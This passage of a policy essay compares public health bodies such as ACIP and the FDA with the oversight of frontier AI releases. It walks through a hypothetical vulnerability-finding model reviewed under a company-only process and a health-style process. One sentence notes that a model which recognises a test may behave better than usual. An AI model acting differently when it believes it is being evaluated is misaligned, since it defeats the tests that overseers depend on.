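At a hearing on 6 October, the appeal judges had doubts about the order. The chief judge, David Barron, said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Another judge asked whether the paediatricians would still have suffered an injury if the suspended members had adopted exactly the recommendations the paediatricians wanted. Malone and Malone's *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* reports that the academy's lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced. Lazar would probably agree, since he thinks good results don't make up for the wrong people deciding. But US courts usually require a concrete injury, so a duty to balance a committee can be hard to enforce even when an agency has plainly ignored it.

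The academy has interests too, since it receives money from the vaccine makers Pfizer, Moderna, Merck and Sanofi, according to tdefender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*. The article quotes the top lawyer of Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to lead and that is suing the academy. The funding is a reason to check the academy's medical claims against other evidence, but it doesn't affect whether a psychiatrist or a transplant surgeon has the vaccine expertise that ACIP's charter requires.

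Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in August 2026 recommending fewer vaccines for most children. ACIP has not met since December 2025. The CDC asked for nominations for new members on 30 October, and the next meeting is scheduled for 24–26 February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*. Much of the flu season for which Moderna made its new vaccine will be over by then.

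## Which public health duties could apply to AI developers

Moderna made the vaccine mFLUSIVA, paid for its trials and hopes to profit from it, but has no vote on who should receive it. That vote belongs to members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), who don't own the vaccine. A frontier developer owns the model it judges, so it is in Moderna's position rather than ACIP's. Asking the developer to behave like a public health body therefore means asking a manufacturer to be impartial about its own product.

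Some of a health body's duties, such as publishing the reasons for a decision, don't depend on impartiality. OpenAI could do this now for its releases without anyone's permission. It could not offer an independent appeal against a release, because it would be choosing who hears the appeal.

### What a drug maker gives up

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) contrasts AI companies, which test their models privately, with drug makers, which must run clinical trials under the FDA's framework. Both test their own products, but a drug maker must also agree on its methods with the regulator, submit the results and wait for a decision.

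*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may take the next step. For drugs, these steps begin long before a sale, since a company needs FDA clearance before it tests a new drug on people. FDA staff then see the results at roughly the same time as the company.

Agreeing on the tests in advance matters because a developer could otherwise run many and report only one that its safeguards passed. Suppose a developer could test its safeguards in 20 slightly different ways, and weak safeguards had an independent 5% chance of passing each test by luck. They would have a 64% chance of passing at least one. If the developer had to name a single test beforehand, the chance would be 5%.

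A developer could on its own register its tests before running them and give every result to an outside evaluator, but someone else has to make the release decision.

### Nine duties and who could adopt them

| Duty | Does it carry over to a developer? | Could a developer adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Public mandate | Does not fit | No, a legislature has to grant it |
| Loyalty to the population | Needs changing | Partly, through its directors' duties |
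| Declaration and recusal | Declaration transfers; recusal needs changing | Declaration only, unless outsiders can take over the decision |
| Separation of maker and assessor | Does not fit inside one company | Only registering tests and sharing results |
| Consultation | Transfers, with an earlier start | Yes |
| Published reasons | Transfers | Yes |
| Appeal | Needs changing | No, someone else has to hear it |
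| Proportionality | Transfers, but needs a common scale | Yes, on its own scale |
| Monitoring after release | Transfers for hosted models; does not fit published weights | Yes, for hosted models |

A company cannot give itself a public mandate. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, points out that Congress created the FDA, that the public can comment on its rules, and that people can challenge its decisions in court. OpenAI may be sincere about its mission of benefiting humanity, but it gave itself that mission.

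Loyalty to a population is easier to imitate, but a developer first has to look beyond its customers. *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine* argues that ethical frameworks built around individual patients can obscure harms that accumulate across a population. A model could save each of a million users an hour a month while helping criminals defraud people who have never used it, and customer surveys would miss those victims. A developer could make its directors responsible for third parties as well, and report the effects on them separately. OpenAI's agreement with California is a partial step towards this. Identifying the relevant population is harder for a developer than for a national health agency, because a model can affect people in every country.

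AI developers could easily adopt the duty to declare interests. For each release, Anthropic could state roughly how much company stock each person who approved it owns. Requiring people with a financial interest to recuse themselves would be harder, because it would leave a developer with almost nobody to decide.

Consultation on an AI model has to start before the developer's staff use the model widely. A vaccine committee can hold its hearing shortly before the vaccine reaches clinics, because hardly anyone is exposed to the vaccine until then.

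The duty to publish reasons for a decision could apply to AI developers almost unchanged. *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026) reports that the FDA now publishes the letters telling companies why it rejected their drugs. A developer could publish similar letters about models it holds back. OpenAI's safety chief explained in general terms why the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a formal letter could have recorded which tests the model failed, by how much and who made the decision.

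An appeal inside the company would go to colleagues of the people who made the decision, so appeals need an independent body. Third parties should be able to appeal, as should developers whose models the body has refused.

Proportionality means matching the precautions to the danger. The FDA puts the riskiest medical devices in Class III, which faces the strictest review. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on the CDC's biosafety levels. Those levels call for far stronger precautions in a laboratory that handles Ebola than in one that grows yeast. Frontier developers already have tiers of this kind, but each developer writes its own. Ziosi and colleagues list the lack of comparable criteria for acceptable risk as an open problem.

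Monitoring could work better for hosted models than it does for drugs. A developer can look for signs of misuse in the requests that reach its servers, whereas a drug maker often depends on a doctor noticing a side effect and reporting it. But companies may not keep promises to study a product after its release. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies.

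### A flaw-finding model under two processes

An AI model that is exceptionally good at finding serious software flaws could help a water company repair its systems or help a criminal gang break into them. The developer could decide alone whether to release it, or submit it to a regulator modelled on public health bodies.

| | Company-only process | Health-style process |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Safety staff, product managers and a few large customers | The developer, independent testers, hospitals, utilities and anyone who sends a comment |
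| Who votes | Nobody; the chief executive decides | An advisory panel of 11, minus anyone with a conflict; the regulator then decides |
| What is published | A summary of the tests on launch day | Test results, declared interests, votes and reasons before launch, but no working attacks |
| How long it takes | 21 days | 14 days for selected defenders, 77 for everyone else |
| What it could miss | Harm to people who aren't customers | Flaws that stay open during the review |

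In the company-only process, safety staff report that the safeguards block 97% of attempts to misuse the model. Product managers mention that a rival plans to launch next month. The chief executive approves the release on day 14, and the model goes on sale a week later.

In the health-style process, an independent tester points out that a gang can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. An engineer from a water company adds that the water company can update its control systems only during a yearly shutdown. One panel member, who works for the developer's largest investor, withdraws. The other ten vote seven to three for release, provided that the developer suspends accounts after repeated attempts at misuse. The developer might have thought of this safeguard itself, but its own process gave outsiders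 no chance to suggest it.

The early access on day 14 resembles an emergency authorisation. In a declared emergency, US law lets the FDA authorise an unapproved product if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks and there is no adequate alternative. The FDA did this for the first COVID-19 vaccines.

The harm from the delay depends largely on this early access. Suppose defenders would repair 40 serious flaws a week if all of them had the model. Under the company-only process, they would have had it for eight weeks by day 77 and repaired 320 flaws. Under the health-style process without early access, they would have repaired none by then. If the early group included the organisations responsible for 80% of repairs, it would repair 32 flaws a week for nine weeks, or 288 in total. Criminals would have had no access through the developer, compared with eight weeks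 under the company-only process.

If the early group made only 40% of repairs, the total would fall to 144. The regulator would therefore have to find the right defenders, including small utilities and volunteer programmers, rather than copy the developer's customer list.

The health-style process has other weaknesses. The regulator might be too cautious, like any outsider with a veto. The process also takes 77 days, much longer than the 30 days the US government may take under the June executive order, which Cameron (2026) covers in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The extra time allows for a public hearing, which the order does not require.

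Neither process covers what the model did before day 1. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs, and later submit a case that each run is acceptably safe. Regulators might eventually have to approve some runs in advance, as they already do for certain dangerous biological experiments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a version of approval regulation in which a developer makes its safety case before development begins. A review that early could have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI's application would probably have understated the danger because its own staff misjudged it.

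### A decade of proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2016. The idea became much more prominent in 2023, when Sam Altman recommended to a US Senate subcommittee creating an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Two detailed studies of the FDA comparison followed, with conflicting conclusions about what such an agency should approve.

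The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts. It concluded that foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other products run on, are at least as complex as Class III medical devices and more novel. It recommended an approval gate for the models themselves, where developers would have to demonstrate safety. Its main reason was that any flaw in a model will already have spread once thousands of companies have built products on it.

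The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) called an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and took no position on whether to create a new agency. It found that the FDA's approach translates best to particular applications. A regulator can count the tumours a scan-reading program misses, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with the base model it is built on. AI Now thought that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, might offer better lessons for base models.

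Each argument is persuasive for a different kind of harm. A hospital regulator can judge the scan-reading program, but the ability to break into networks belongs to the model itself, and attackers can use it without anyone building an application first. A sensible division would be to examine models for a few severe harms, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave most other uses to existing regulators. This is narrower than the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal but much easier to carry out.

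The two institutes also drew different lessons from the FDA's funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute favoured compulsory industry fees to make a regulator independent. It noted that Britain's aviation regulator has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, which gives an idea of the scale required. AI Now warned that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them leverage. A levy fixed by law, with no negotiation over the budget, would largely address both concerns.

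AI Now also stressed that the FDA does not work alone. Doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug, and insurers can refuse to pay for it. AI has few equivalents so far, although cyberattack insurers could refuse to cover businesses that use a poorly tested model.

In a 2024 study, Carpenter and Ezell asked what approval regulation needs in order to work. Frontier AI meets some of their conditions. The main developers are few and well known, and training a new model needs so much computing power that a regulator could probably detect it. Drug makers behave well with the FDA because they will soon need its approval for another product, and this incentive should be even stronger for a company that releases several models a year. Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established ways to measure catastrophic risk.

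Some public health scholars preferred to start with voluntary standards. In *AI Governance* (2024), Wagner, Doerr and Schmit applied the principle of harm reduction, which favours a workable improvement over an ideal solution that may never happen. They argued that standards can adapt faster than laws and that governments can add enforcement later, as US regulators do when they rely on a private body's accreditation of hospitals. Anthropic and OpenAI have since adapted their voluntary rules quickly, but some of the changes removed or loosened their strictest commitments, which strengthens the case for adding enforcement.

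The phrase came up again in Washington in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the government might require AI models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". Görgen replied that the plan then under discussion had little in common with the FDA, because it was voluntary and assigned testing to intelligence agencies, which classify their work by default.

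In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposed a security review agency with its own legal powers, including proportionate remedies for emergencies. He answered the objection that industry would capture such an agency by arguing that a company's unvalidated claims had already determined a public decision in the Fable shutdown.

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, also wanted FDA-style approval for AI. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) adds that Hinton put the cost of satisfying the FDA at around a billion dollars and wanted the cost for AI to be at least as high. Anthropic could afford this, since it has committed roughly 500 times as much to chips and data centres, but a small company could not. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests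 lighter requirements for small companies with fewer users. That would be reasonable for a chatbot, but a small company's model could be just as useful to a hacker as a large company's.

### Where the drug comparison breaks down

Drug trials count outcomes such as heart attacks or deaths. Regulators usually know which outcomes to look for, and large samples let them estimate how often those outcomes occur. For example, a trial of 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. Nobody can estimate how often releasing a model would lead to disaster this way, because a model can't be released 3,000 times.

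Drug regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. A cancer trial might measure tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. For the flaw-finding model, a regulator could measure how many simulated networks it breaks into unaided, or how many hours a skilled team needs to get past its safeguards. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* describes the choice of endpoints as a strength of the FDA model, because it lets a regulator fit the proof it requires to the product.

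Doctors can eventually check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but no comparable record links AI test scores to real attacks. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Tests also tend to cover what people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell cite the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Ziosi and colleagues similarly question whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all, because engineers designed them for mature technologies.

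The FDA didn't start with good measurements either. A 1906 law let the government act against bad drugs only once they were on the market. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became mandatory in 1962. AI Now quotes the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI may therefore lack good tests partly because no regulator demands them. But AI regulators may not have decades to learn, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that it could be hard to recover if the most severe harm came early.

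A regulator could manage general-purpose models as long as it doesn't try to approve every use. For example, it could clear a model for public access but require identity checks for the tools that find software flaws. Deciding what triggers a review is harder. AI Now points out that the FDA's rules apply when a company markets a drug, and suggests that a rule based on sales might raise fewer free-speech problems for AI. But developers often give away model weights, and they use new models internally before selling them. A rule based on sales wouldn't cover either case, so the trigger should be access or use.

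A single approval quickly goes out of date when a product is updated often. Regulators of medical software partly address this with predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes future changes and how it will test them. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that the American, Canadian and British regulators have agreed on five principles for such plans. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a related proposal to update medical AI under the rules of a continuing trial instead of evaluating one frozen version.

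The developer of the flaw-finding model could agree to a new review whenever an update raised the model's success rate on simulated attacks more than five percentage points above that of the last version the regulator reviewed. If each update were compared only with the previous version, ten updates of four points each could add 40 points without a review.

The need for secrecy is a good reason not to publish working attacks, but it is seldom a reason to withhold the rules. When Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in October, outsiders still didn't know which models the US framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with other governments. Publishing either answer seems unlikely to help a hacker. De Mooy's proposal to publish the criteria and keep the test methods secret would also work for a regulator modeled on those in public health.

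Rival countries are a more serious problem. If a foreign drug fails to win approval in the United States, American patients mostly avoid its side effects, but a hacker can use a foreign model against an American hospital whatever the US regulator decides. Chinese developers may also reject the idea behind restrictions. The founder of Zhipu AI argues that security comes from broad access, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

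Other countries sometimes adopt stricter rules without being forced to. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States but later moved towards the American standard. Rasser also wants allied countries to recognise one another's AI reviews, which would spare developers from repeating them. Neither voluntary adoption nor mutual recognition would stop a determined rival. If a rival published a comparable model 120 days after the American developer finished its own, defenders would have 43 days to prepare if they had to wait for the full 77-day review, and 106 days if they had access from day 14.

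The comparison fails most clearly for published weights. A regulator can approve a drug on condition that the company completes further studies, and withdraw it if the results are bad. A hosted model could similarly receive permission for six months that expired automatically if the developer missed a deadline for reporting the model's effects. This would avoid the problem of the 59 unfulfilled drug commitments. But expiring permission can't work for weights that thousands of people have already copied. A regulator should therefore require a period of hosted use and much stronger evidence before it allows publication.

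Refusing permission to release a model also leaves more danger behind than refusing most drugs. Few thieves would want a drug that failed its trials, but a model that is too dangerous to release may be exactly what a spy agency wants to steal. The developer would still need to guard the model after being refused permission.

### Lives lost to delay

Opponents of an AI regulator often cite the FDA as an example of what to avoid. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter article written after Hassett's remarks, gives the example of the heart drug propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it reached Europe, but not for high blood pressure and chest pain until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to this type of drug cost thousands of lives a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for harmful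 drugs but never sees the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting. Marchand, in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, similarly fears that officials would refuse life-saving AI services on a hunch.

The point about blame is good, and it applies to the imaginary regulator of the flaw-finding model. Out of Control's comparison of timescales is weaker. It compares the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model lasts, but the drug figure starts at discovery and includes years of laboratory work and trials. If a model stayed current for a year, a 30-day review would take up 8% of that time and a 77-day review 21%, which are substantial delays but far shorter than a decade.

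Much of the delay to drugs also comes from having to prove that they work, a requirement that an AI regulator might not need. The economist Tomas Philipson argues that most of the time goes on this rather than on proving safety. In a paper reported by Fox News, he estimates that shortening the FDA's effectiveness reviews by a year could create more than $10 trillion in value. A regulator that tested AI models only for severe harms could be much faster. But AI Now wants developers to prove benefits as well, because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing what society gets in return. A compromise would be to ask for proof of benefits only when a serious risk remains after the developer has added safeguards.

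The FDA can also be too lenient. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the standard of proof that would minimise the combined harm from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones. A conventional trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment in their analysis, they found that 27.9% would be better. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, even 2.5% was too lax.

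By the same reasoning, an AI regulator should accept weaker evidence for giving hospital security teams access to a hosted model, which it can reverse within a day, than for publishing the model's weights. Out of Control also supports early access for cyber defenders, so its position might be compatible with giving hospital teams this access.

AI is also putting pressure on the FDA to review drugs faster. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that AI will produce a growing number of new drug candidates and that companies will push for smaller or shorter trials. It argues that the agency must avoid becoming a bottleneck but must not accept weaker evidence just because discovery is faster. More reviewers would reduce delays without weakening the evidence required, and the same is true for reviews of AI models.

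Out of Control also describes the AIDS patients who protested outside the FDA in 1988 for access to experimental drugs. They had a strong case, since they were dying and would have borne most of the risk themselves. By contrast, a company that releases a model that can find software flaws exposes hospitals, water companies and their customers to a risk they have not agreed to take. Some of them would probably accept that risk in return for safer software, but the developer would have to ask them.
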